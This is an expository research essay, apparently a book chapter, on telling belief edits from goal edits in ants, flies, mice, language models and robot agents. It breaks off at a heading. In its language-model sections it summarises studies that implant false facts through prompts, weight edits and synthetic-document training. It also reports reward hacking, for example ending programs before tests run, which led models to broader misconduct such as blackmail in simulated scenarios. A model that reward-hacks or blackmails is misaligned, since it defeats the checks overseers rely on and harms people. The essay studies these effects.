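The landmark plays the same role as the real target in a visible-target test. If it stays in view, it may correct the compass before the fly has finished turning, so it would be better to hide it and show it again after the turn. The goal-edited fly should keep to its new course only while the goal signal stays where the edit put it. Flies can hold a goal for a long time, so one that returned to its old course after the laser was switched off might have kept the old goal stored somewhere else.

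The 60% of trials in which the compass patch didn't return are harder to explain. Rayshubskiy and colleagues used only trials in which the patch had been stable beforehand. That stability suggests that the fly was walking towards a goal, but they had to infer the goal from the fly's behaviour. The delay before the turn also varied.

Holding the compass or the goal signal at a fixed value would separate the two in a different way. If an experimenter held the compass at one reading, turning wouldn't change the reading, so the fly would keep turning in circles. Holding the goal signal fixed produces a steady course, as it did in the FC2 experiment. But adding 90° to every compass reading would also produce a steady course, and the landmark couldn't correct the offset, so the fly's behavior would look the same as that of a fly with a new goal.

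Attraction can also produce the same turn. Rayshubskiy and colleagues recorded from a steering neuron called DNa02, which often fired a burst just before the fly compensated for the false compass reading. It also fired before the fly turned towards an imaginary smell, which the researchers created by activating the odour receptors on one antenna. Turning towards a smell doesn't require the fly to compare its heading with a goal. DNa02 therefore carries the same steering command whether the cause is a compass error or a smell.

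### Ants that search where the nest should be

An experimenter can give an ant a false belief about where its nest is by moving the ant, without access to its brain. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on salt flats in Tunisia with few landmarks. As it looks for food, it uses the sky to track its direction, keeps track of how far it has walked, and combines the two into a *home vector*, a running estimate of the nest's distance and direction. If an experimenter picks up an ant that has found food and puts it down somewhere else, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, so it misses the nest.

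Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018), in *Two distance memories in desert ants*, trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a straight metal channel. They then moved the ants to a second straight metal channel and recorded where each ant first turned round, which marks the start of its search for the nest. They took the median position of the next five turns as the centre of the search.

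Ants measure distance partly by their strides and partly by how fast the ground appears to move beneath them. The researchers could remove the second source by painting over the lower half of the ants' eyes:

| When the lower eyes were covered | First turn | Centre of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Only for 30 seconds at the feeder | 10.80 m | 10.75 m |
| On the way out and the way home | 11.40 m | 11.30 m |
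| On the way out only | 10.50 m | 9.80 m |
| On the way home only | 6.10 m | 5.70 m |
| On the way home, until the first turn | 7.65 m | 15.80 m |

Ants whose eyes were covered on both journeys ran about the right distance, so covering the eyes didn't by itself shorten the run. The run was short only when the ants had used both sources on the way out and lost one on the way home.

The bottom row is the most useful for telling a belief from a goal. These ants had stopped short and begun to search, but when the researchers uncovered their eyes, the ants set off again in the same direction and searched about 8 metres further on. An ant whose goal had become a spot 7 or 8 metres along the channel would have had no reason to leave. The ants also held on to their food throughout, which Wolf and colleagues take as a sign that they were still trying to get home.

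Wolf and colleagues suggest that the ant keeps two memories of distance, one based on strides and one on vision. On their account, the visual memory doesn't run down while the eyes are covered, so it is still full when the ant begins to search, and it makes the ant walk further once the eyes are uncovered. They can't yet say how the memories combine. The 6-metre run would fit a weighted sum in which strides count for about 60% of the distance, or a competition in which the fuller memory makes the other run down faster.

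In an earlier experiment, published in 2006, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf changed the ants' strides instead. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristle and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts ran too far before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs stopped too soon. Ants that walked both ways on their altered legs searched at about the right distance, so the error came from a mismatch between the outward and homeward journeys, as it had with the eye covers. In both experiments, the ants went to the wrong place because they had misjudged how far they had gone, and nothing suggests that they wanted anything but the nest.

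The searches are slightly weaker evidence. Waldner and Merkle (2018) explain that an ant searching open ground walks in loops, returning to where it started searching and setting out again in a new direction. The loops grow with time and are larger after a longer trip, when the ant's estimate of its position is likely to be less accurate. This is a sensible way to look for a nest that is probably close to the expected spot but might not be. It resembles the five-box example, in which the agent eventually returns to its favourite box after finding the others empty.

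But Waldner and Merkle's simulated ant can imitate recorded searches without a map of where it has already looked. It uses only its home vector, the direction of its last step and some random disturbance. A term in the equations pulls it back to the centre, and without that term it stays away from the centre. So even widening loops don't prove that an animal becomes less confident that the nest is at the centre each time it passes through and finds nothing. They do show that the ant has a way of looking for something, which an animal with the goal of being at the spot wouldn't need.

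### Running past the nest

A real nest gives off a plume of carbon dioxide that ants can follow to the entrance. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden, 2026) tested ants placed half a metre downwind of their own nest while their home vectors pointed elsewhere. This is close to a visible-target test, with smell in place of sight.

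The ants had been to a feeder 12 metres from the nest. Some had run only 2 metres of the way home in another field before the researchers caught them again, so they still had 10 metres left on their home vectors. Over 90% of these ants ignored the plume and ran away from the nest. Of those that had completed all 12 metres, 97% followed the plume immediately.

The ants that ran past the plume did so because they wanted to go home and had good reason to distrust the smell, though an observer who saw only those ants might conclude that they no longer wanted to go home. Every nest of this species gives off carbon dioxide, and ants from different colonies attack one another. If a plume is just as likely to come from a foreign nest as from the ant's own, smelling it doesn't change the odds of which nest it is. An ant with 10 metres to go should therefore treat the plume as coming from a foreign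 nest.

Spehr and colleagues also let ants finish their run and search until they were 10 metres from the centre of the search. These ants had a home vector as long as that of the ants that ran past, but 70% of them followed the plume into their nest. This is what we would expect if the failed search had lowered their confidence in the home vector. The change also put the ants at risk. When the researchers released searching ants near a foreign nest, most followed the plume at first and then turned away, but a third went in and the residents attacked them.

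The searching ants had also spent longer in the heat, which might have made them desperate. To check, the researchers kept ants in the sun with 10 metres still to run. 80% of the ants ignored their own nest's plume after 10 minutes, 80% after an hour and 76% after two hours, although some ants in the one-hour and two-hour groups died before the test. Time and heat therefore don't explain the difference.

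The results still don't show that an ant weighs evidence, because it may have a simple switch that blocks plume-following during the run home and allows it during a search. Spehr and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which the ant's situation matters as well as the length of its home vector. They leave open whether the ant has one home vector or two, and they tested only one distance. If ants became steadily more willing to follow a plume the longer they searched, that would suggest growing doubt, whereas a sudden change at the first turn would suggest a switch.

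With either mechanism, an animal whose goal never changes can fail the visible-target test while heading to an empty place and pass it after arriving.

### Mice that licked too early or ran too far

Researchers can directly alter a mouse's sense of place. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which is active mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a 2-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone that began at 160 cm, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, the trial ended and the mouse faced a white screen for at least ten seconds.

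Each time a mouse passed the 105 cm mark, the researchers used a laser to activate place cells for about a second. When the cells had fields in the reward zone, the mice licked more there at the mark, well before the zone. The result comes from 12 sessions with 8 mice, and an average of only about 15 cells responded to the laser. Activating cells with fields at the start of the track didn't increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of cells that weren't place cells.

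The laser may have made the mouse believe it was in the reward zone, which is the obvious reading, or it may have triggered licking without any belief about place. A belief about being in the reward zone would be a false belief about the animal's own position, as with the fly's compass. Barnstedt, Mocellin and Remy (2024), in *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, stimulated the connections from the hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in choosing actions for reward, in four mice that had learned to lick a spout for rewards. When stimulated at an unmarked spot on a treadmill, the mice slowed down and, for up to two seconds, moved their mouths as if to lick. Reward-zone cells could act through the same connections. Robinson and colleagues add that some of the cells they activated may represent reward itself and not a place, though they estimate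 only one or two per session.

The mice's behavior when no reward came doesn't decide between these readings. They got nothing for licking early, and a mouse that persisted soon reached the limit of ten licks, which ended the trial. This limit cuts the empty-arrival test short while evidence is still accumulating. Over the ten minutes of stimulation, the mice kept slowing down near the stimulated point and began to do so earlier, eventually before the laser came on, as though they had learned to expect something there. The extra licking and slowing were gone in the five minutes after the researchers turned the laser off. This could be because cues on the track corrected a false belief, or because the laser had been triggering the actions and no longer was.

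After these sessions, the mice also licked less in the real reward zone, and many place fields had shifted towards the middle of the track. The laser had evidently changed the mice's map of the track as well as activating part of it, so even a second of stimulation on each run may not count as a clean released edit.

Activating the start-zone cells gave clearer evidence of a false belief. The researchers stimulated them at the same 105 cm mark, after the mouse had left the start zone. Mice then spent more time beyond the reward zone than before, and in some sessions they ran right through it more often. On those runs they licked less inside the zone. If the stimulation made a mouse believe it was still near the start, we would expect it to overrun the reward zone. It is hard to see why a triggered action or an attraction to the stimulated spot would take effect half a metre later.

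Here too, an animal passed what it was after. The laser had been off for some time, and the pictures along the track showed the mouse where it really was. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation set back the mouse's estimate of how far it had gone, and that the visual cues didn't fully correct it. No one had changed what the mice wanted, but they seem to have kept a false belief after the stimulation ended, despite some contrary evidence.

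### A place paired with reward during sleep

A place cell can also fire while the animal is asleep and nowhere near the cell's place field. de Lavilleon and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, used this to connect a place with a reward that the mouse had never had there. They found a place cell in each of five mice and let the mouse sleep for an hour. Whenever they detected the cell firing, they stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that mice will work hard to have stimulated. The mice received an average of nearly 600 stimulations each.

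When the mice woke, the researchers put them back in the arena for one-minute trials from different starting points outside the place field, the first on the opposite side of the arena. Their paths suggested that they headed directly for the place field, and they entered it significantly sooner than before the sleep session. Over the first four trials in which they explored, they spent four to five times as much of their time there as before. All five mice changed in the same direction. Two other mice, for which the stimulation turned out not to be rewarding, showed no such preference.

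The mice received no reward during these trials, like rats in probe trials in the Morris water maze, and their preference for the place seemed to fade. In the first two trials, their behaviour differed significantly from before in how soon they reached the place, how close they stayed to it and how much time they spent there. In the third and fourth, none of these differences was significant. De Lavilleon and colleagues say this is consistent with the mice learning that the place no longer brings reward, but isn't statistical proof. With only five mice, a difference can lose significance without shrinking much, and the researchers didn't directly compare the early and late trials.

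If the preference did fade, the mice weren't pursuing a fixed goal of being in that place. They may have believed the place held a reward and then found that it didn't. De Lavilleon and colleagues lean towards this account, describing the result as an explicit memory that the mice could use to pursue a goal.

The other possibility is that the mice had no false belief and the place had simply become attractive. According to Medical Xpress (2015), the researchers said they hadn't created new memories but had changed how the mice responded to something they already remembered. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, said the study had shown that the "emotional value" of a location could change (The Scientist, reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project as *False memories implanted in mouse's brain during sleep*). On that reading, the pairing would be a salience edit, or a goal edit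 if the mice had come to want to be in the place for its own sake.

Sleep can affect how animals respond to places without affecting what they remember. In *Natural VTA activity during NREM sleep influences future exploratory behavior*, Harris, Kollo and colleagues (2022) silenced cells in a reward-related brain area while mice were in deep sleep. The mice remembered a maze as well as before but were less inclined to explore, though the researchers had expected their memory to be impaired. This makes the value explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because silencing these cells isn't the same as adding a reward.

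Robinson and colleagues also caution that the stimulation probably rewarded all the brain activity at that moment, not only the chosen place cell. The mice clearly learned something about the right place, but what they learned may not have been as simple as "there is a reward here".

The fading doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because a liking for a place may also wear off when nothing good happens there. An experimenter could help distinguish them by making the mouse want the brain stimulation less before it returns to the arena, for example by pairing the stimulation with something unpleasant in another cage after the mouse wakes. A mouse that goes to the place because it expects the stimulation should then lose interest in going, even on its first trial, whereas a mouse that has come to like the place itself should still head straight for it.

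## Language models steered or trained toward a claim and then contradicted

A language model is easier to contradict than a mouse heading for a place that holds no reward, because the evidence can be a sentence and the model can reply. But a model doesn't walk anywhere, so the experiments need a substitute for the phantom target. In the experiments closest to the two tests, researchers pushed a model towards a false claim, a persona (a character whose opinions the model gives) or an unrelated topic.

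| What the edit points to | What contradicts it | How long the edit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim, such as the wrong result of a vote | Arguments or documents in the conversation | Training changes the weights, so the claim is back at the start of every conversation |
| A persona, or its absence | Example answers in the prompt | The steering is active when the model answers |
| A topic unrelated to the question | The model's own text, read against the question | The steering continues at every word |

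The visible-target test applies fairly well to language models, because contrary evidence can appear in the text before the model has finished writing. The empty-arrival test has a looser counterpart, in which the model rereads its output and detects that it hasn't answered the question.

### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, believe 24 false facts. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The rest were invented versions of recent events, some from before the model's training data ended and some from after. For each fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then used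 three methods:

- They had another model write 20 system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, and used whichever was most convincing.
- They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a method that changes a single layer so that the model's internal code for a subject leads to a different answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake.
- They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

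The last two methods change the weights, so they aren't activation steering, but they raise the same question about what the change did.

A model that believes a fact should use it even when nobody asks about it. After implanting the cake temperature, for example, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven. Models that had the fact in their prompt or had been trained on the documents usually used it in tasks like this. The weight edits did badly and often installed one consequence of a fact without the rest.

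### How the facts stood up to challenge

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in several ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They showed it a passage containing the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with it. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Facts implanted by a prompt often did not survive, and those implanted by weight edits did no better. Facts implanted by documents mostly survived, except the absurd ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage.

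Longer reasoning made little difference. In a test with six facts and a different model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers let the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to look for contradictions. It switched between the false and true versions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

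Belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when the researchers inserted into the conversation a web search result that gave the full true account. Pointing out contradictions between an implanted fact and the rest of the model's knowledge had much less effect.

### Deep belief or no belief

Slocum and colleagues treat surviving a challenge as a sign of deep belief. Smith's criterion seems to imply the opposite, since a belief is supposed to give way when its holder perceives that it is false. A state that nothing could change would look more like a fixed goal of asserting the claim.

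The conflict is smaller than it looks because most of the challenges contained little evidence. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, by 52% to 48%. In the published debate, the opponent argues that such a narrow win couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, but doesn't mention that voters had rejected the amendment, with about 59% against. Someone who correctly remembered a 52–48 result would be right not to change their mind because of that argument. Telling the model that it had been trained on something false is better evidence, but it doesn't identify which claim was false.

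The search result did contain strong evidence, and the implanted facts responded to it as beliefs should. But the researchers also showed an unedited model a search result that supported the *false* account. The unedited model then gave the false account instead of the true one, and for most kinds of fact the effect was about as large as in the edited model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether both models changed their beliefs or just repeated an authoritative document. If they changed their beliefs, an implanted fact responds to evidence much as real knowledge does.

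The correction lasts only as long as the conversation, because the weights still hold the false fact and the next conversation starts with it. Training a model on a false fact is therefore like an edit that the experimenter reapplies at the start of each conversation, leaving the rest of the conversation for evidence to have an effect.

The model probably never believed the prompted facts, so dropping them when challenged doesn't show that it corrected a false belief. This is so even though a state that disappears when challenged seems to pass Smith's test. The instruction "Answer according to what you actually believe" gave the model a reason to stop pretending, but no evidence about how Kansas voted. For comparison, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions and much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its answers.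 When a false answer would have caused real harm, it dropped the pretence more readily than the document-trained model dropped the fact, at least for the technical claims and the events from before the cutoff.

This is evidence that document training does more than teach a role, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that facts implanted this way could still be role-play, or could hold in some contexts and not in others, as the inverse cube law did. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a model playing a persona asserts something the persona would have believed, the researchers reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and a judge records whether the model defends the claim. A model that was only acting well would defend it too, so a high rate of defence doesn't by itself show that the model believes the claim.

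It is harder to call these facts beliefs given how the models acquired them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the models' adherence to the absurd facts but had little or no effect on the others. A person who had read a claim only in documents marked as false would have no reason to accept it.

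Document training also had a side effect that resembles a salience edit. After some versions of the training, a model taught a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. When researchers asked models to name something false they had recently learned, the models mentioned the implanted fact about as often as when asked for something true. So the fact was salient whether or not the model took it to be true. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each document with a fixed marker greatly reduced these intrusions but reduced belief only slightly on most measures, so salience and belief can change separately, at least in this case.

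### Looking inside, and looking later

A model that only acts as if a claim is true can give the same answers as one that believes it, so researchers have also looked for signs of disbelief in the network's activity. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes usually classified the implanted facts as true. But they also did this for facts supplied in a prompt, which the models abandoned when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

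A stricter probe searched for any single direction in the model's activity that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented events from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have responded to quirks of the documents, such as their unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

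Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief more directly. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a tag before its document, to teach the model to treat the tag's contents as knowledge. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning their source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. They also translated activity from the middle layers into words and checked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the tag, and nearly absent when the trained model did.

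The new facts were less robust than this suggests. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it backed down more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Further training to stop the model from citing the tag made it hold out longer, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this trains the same behaviour they use to measure belief. The model may look more convinced only because it has learned not to mention its source.

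Another approach is to check whether an implanted belief affects what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did this using reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave more widely, including blackmail in simulated scenarios. A prompt saying that cheating is acceptable during the training prevents the wider misbehavior, apparently because the model no longer learns that it is the kind of system that does bad things.

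Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to endorse this view and held to it under hostile prompts and in debate. Then they trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The prompt still lowered the score to near that of models that hadn't learned to cheat.

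The belief passed the challenges but failed to do what a single sentence in the prompt could do, even though prompting was the shallower method in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. The documents did shape later learning when they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model hadn't already connected with it, but they failed to override an existing link. The view that cheating is acceptable is also partly a value, so the result may not apply to a claim about a vote in Kansas. But it does show that a belief can hold up in an argument without doing everything else a belief should do.

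### Steering and evidence on one scale

In the five-box example, the agent changed course only when a sighting of the cheese outweighed odds of 36 to 1. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026).

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say various things, such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. For each question, one of the two answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 other questions, all answered as the persona would. The researchers also used a steering vector to steer the model towards or away from the persona.

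Their model of the results starts from Bayes' rule. The odds that the persona applies are the prior odds multiplied by how much better the persona explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior and that examples supply the evidence:

log odds = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the log odds with no steering and no examples, *m* is the steering strength (negative when steering away from the persona), and *N* is the number of examples. The constants *a* and *γ* convert steering and examples into log odds. If *α* were 0, every example would count equally, but a value between 0 and 1 makes each new example count for less than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log odds)).

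The steering term is a simple product under the assumption that the log odds depend linearly on how far the network's activity extends along one direction, which represents the concept. Adding *m* copies of that direction then shifts the log odds by *m* times a constant, whatever the prompt contains.

The model should tip from its ordinary answers to the persona's when the log odds reach zero. Solving for *N* gives the tipping point:

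*N** = [−(*am* + *b*) / *γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

For example, take the invented values *a* = 2, *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5:

| Steering strength *m* | Examples needed to tip the model |
|---|---|
| +1 | 4 |
| 0 | 16 |
| −1 | 36 |
| −2 | 64 |

The first unit of steering away from the persona takes 20 extra examples to undo, and the second takes 28, because later examples have less effect.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average answers at some steering strengths and predicted its answers at others. Across five personas, the predicted probabilities correlated with the real ones at *r* = 0.98 on average, and the predicted tipping points correlated with the real ones at *r* = 0.97. The equation fails when steering is very strong. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

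This lets the visible-target test measure how many examples it takes to offset a given amount of steering, as well as whether the model changes its answers. The relevant runs are those with steering away from the persona, because the examples always favoured it. With the invented values above, an experimenter who steers at −2 and shows the model 30 examples would see it keep its ordinary answers, and she might conclude that nothing will change them. But with 64 examples the model would be evenly balanced between its ordinary answers and the persona's, and with more it would adopt the persona. She therefore learns little from a single failed test unless she knows roughly where the tipping point is.

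Evidence can also overcome this edit while it is still in place, because steering adds a constant amount to the log odds, but the contribution of the examples keeps growing as their number increases. With enough examples, the real model's answers matched the persona almost every time, at every steering strength in the working range.

### What the good fit leaves open

The same equation would fit a model that had no beliefs about personas. Suppose the model is more likely to choose an answer the more appealing it is. A standard formula for such choices gives the probability of choosing an answer as 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*)), where *U* is how much more appealing that answer is than the alternative. If steering adds *am* to *U* and the examples add *γN*^(1−*α*), every prediction is identical. So steering could be making the persona attractive, or making the model want to act like it.

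Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of an answer that fits the persona equals the model's belief that the persona applies. This makes the equation easier to fit, but it means the data can't show whether the model's behaviour differs from its belief.

The examples are also ambiguous. An agent that glimpses the cheese learns where it is, but a model shown a hundred questions answered as a psychopath would answer them also learns how it is supposed to answer. The examples could work as evidence about which character the model is playing or as an instruction to play that character, and a model with a new goal might well drop that goal if instructed to.

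Varying how informative the examples are would help show whether a model is weighing evidence or being drawn into a pattern of answers. A psychopath and an ordinary assistant would answer some statements the same way, so those statements are no evidence either way. A model weighing evidence should ignore them, while one being drawn into a pattern might not. The equation can't capture this difference because it counts all examples equally.

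### A model that interrupts itself

In those experiments, the researchers supplied the contrary text, whereas McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that contradict themselves. They asked the models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet, and steered them towards something unrelated at every word they generated. To find the steering directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.

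In one case, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. It began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a reasonable explanation, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

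Llama 3.3 70B restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models restarted and improved in under 1% of trials. Without steering, none of the five models restarted in 7,892 trials. The comparison shows that steering led to the restarts, but not that the models noticed the steering, because their unsteered answers averaged about 91 out of 100 and left little to correct.

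To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of a steered, off-topic answer, gave it to the same model as though the model had already written it, and let it continue *without* steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. When the researchers left the steering on for the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3%, and about half of the restarts helped. (These questions produced long off-topic passages, which is why the rate is below 7.4%.)

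Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect tampering with its activity. In the control, the steering has stopped and only its effect on the text remains, so the control also works as a released edit. Zhu and Zhu's results suggested that early steered words can prolong an effect after the steering ends. Here, the same kind of text sometimes enabled the model to correct itself.

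A second control tested whether the model stays on topic after a restart only because it has some relevant text to continue from. While the steering was still pushing the model off topic, the researchers gave it an opening of the same length taken from a normal answer. The continuations scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 with no opening and 54.5 for the model's own text after a restart. By that measure, relevant text explains about half of the improvement.

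Selection may explain part of the other half. The 447 episodes in this comparison were recoveries, which McKenzie and colleagues define as restarts that improved the answer. The model's own text therefore came from attempts that had already gone well, while the fresh continuations could go well or badly. The researchers suggest other explanations, including that a correction in the model's own words guides it more strongly than an ordinary opening, or that restarting engages other internal processes.

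### Whether the task survived

The model's own words suggest that it still had the task of answering the question and treated the steered content as a mistake. If so, the steering was a salience edit. The model went back to the original question, as did the unsteered model that had read the same off-topic text, whose task nobody had altered.

But the question remained in the model's context throughout. The researchers steered the words it generated, so its stored activity from the question was probably intact. A model that had lost the task could have recovered it from the question. The model might also have misread the question as being about body positions and then corrected that reading, in which case the steering would have changed its belief about what the user wanted.

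The trials without a restart don't show that the model had lost the original task either. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the model restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved its answer in 14.8%. It must therefore have been able to recover in many trials where it would otherwise have stayed off topic. The model may also have recovered without saying so, which the main measure couldn't detect.

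A model can say "I made a mistake" without returning to its task. When the researchers trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise.

Silencing 26 features associated with self-correction in the larger model reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while silencing random features had no such effect. About half of the 26 were no more active during off-topic text than during relevant text, and some were less active, so this result doesn't identify a mechanism for spotting mistakes.

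A more direct test would block the model's access to the question once the off-topic passage had begun. If the passage contained no clue to the question and the model still returned to probability, its later activity must have retained the task during the steering. If it kept writing about standing and sitting, the task had probably been available only from the prompt.

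## Agents that ignore what they see without being steered

Unsteered agents also head for the wrong place and keep going after they see the right one. If an agent does this often, we learn little about whether steering changed its goal when the steered version ignores the real target. Steering may instead have given it a false belief that it failed to correct, just as it fails to correct others.

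How much we learn from seeing an agent ignore the real target depends on how often an agent with a false belief would ignore it too. Suppose a belief edit and a goal edit are equally likely beforehand, and an agent with a new goal always ignores the real target. If an agent with a false belief ignores the target only 5% of the time, then seeing it ignored makes a goal edit 20 times as likely as a belief edit. If an agent with a false belief ignores it 83% of the time, the rate found in a robot that nobody had steered, a goal edit becomes only 1.2 times as likely.

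### Reaching for where the object used to be

The robot's task in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) was to put a named fruit on a plate. Before the robot began to move, the researchers swapped the positions of the fruit and another object. The robot grasped the fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for the fruit's old location in the other 15. The 3 counts only successful grasps, so the robot may have gone to the right place slightly more often. When the researchers left the objects in place and changed the name in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. It seems to have memorised a layout and a movement to go with it.

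*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes the same habit in something close to an empty-arrival test. When the salad dressing was gone from the scene, the robot still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. The robot also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

These movements look more like triggered ones than like the result of a false belief. But a network can also register an object's new location and still send the arm to the old one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compares how robot models respond when the target has moved. In one model, π0.5, the attention from the object's name to the camera image followed the object to its new place, but the arm mostly went to the places it had learned in training. Cutting a direct pathway from the instruction to the movement raised the number of reaches to moved objects from 29 to 64 out of 200. With the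 objects in their usual places, the cut preserved 199 of 200 reaches.

How far an object has moved also matters. An earlier model, π0, reached some objects that had moved a short way, but almost none that had moved more than 30 cm. The researchers suggest that what the robot sees may refine a movement without redirecting it. If an experimenter puts the real target close to the phantom, a robot like this might pass the visible-target test by adjusting its movement slightly, without correcting any belief.

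### Looking for a knife that is in view

Language models that act in simulated households make a similar mistake. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads that a knife is on the countertop, concludes that it still needs to find one and goes to search. They call this failure to update *belief inertia*.

To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box, and compared the model's scores for the two answers. They then subtracted the same comparison made without the history, because some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened:

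*A* = *y* × [(yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history)]

Here *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if no, so a positive *A* means the agent leans towards the truth. Suppose the true answer is yes, and the scores for "yes" and "no" are 1 and 3 with the history and 2 and 1 without it. Then *A* = (1 − 3) − (2 − 1) = −3, so the agent leans away from the truth.

In 100 cases where an agent had ignored an observation, Wang and colleagues asked such questions at three points. Before the action that led to the observation, *A* was close to zero on average. After the agent had chosen the action but before it saw the result, *A* was strongly negative, as though the agent had assumed what would happen. The observation raised *A* slightly but left it negative.

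That last result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had selected cases in which the agent ignored the observation in its next thought. In a separate check, the answers to the questions matched the agent's next thought more than 90% of the time, so a wrong answer after the observation was almost guaranteed. The 100 cases therefore can't show how often agents ignore evidence. The strong false belief *before* the observation is more informative, because the selection didn't require it.

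The researchers then added a plain description of the true situation to the history. *A* became positive, and the agents completed more of the tasks. The agents had evidently kept their goal but lacked a correct belief. The description may have contained more than the original observation, but the agents had already received the critical fact. The length of the history wasn't the main obstacle, since 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia when the researchers kept only the last two turns.

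If a steered agent ignores a glimpse of the real target but turns around when told plainly where the target is, the edit probably did not change the agent's goal. A language model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted facts behaved similarly, keeping them when presented with arguments against them but often dropping them when given a full account of the truth.

Agents can also learn to respond better to what they observe. Wang and colleagues had agents predict the result of each action, compare it with what happened and write down an updated belief. For a small model that had learned from examples, this raised success on unfamiliar tasks in a simulated science laboratory from 13.7% to 45.3%. For a much larger model that already reasoned before each action, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose only from 47.6% to 49.8%. The tasks were the same with and without the procedure, so regardless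 of an agent's goal, whether it passes a test with contrary evidence depends partly on how it handles observations.

*Theory of Space* (2026) tests a situation closer to one with a moving target. It let agents explore a space, then moved or turned some of the objects and let the agents look again. The agents saw the new arrangement but tended to keep reporting the old coordinates, particularly when they received images.

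### Passing over the answer

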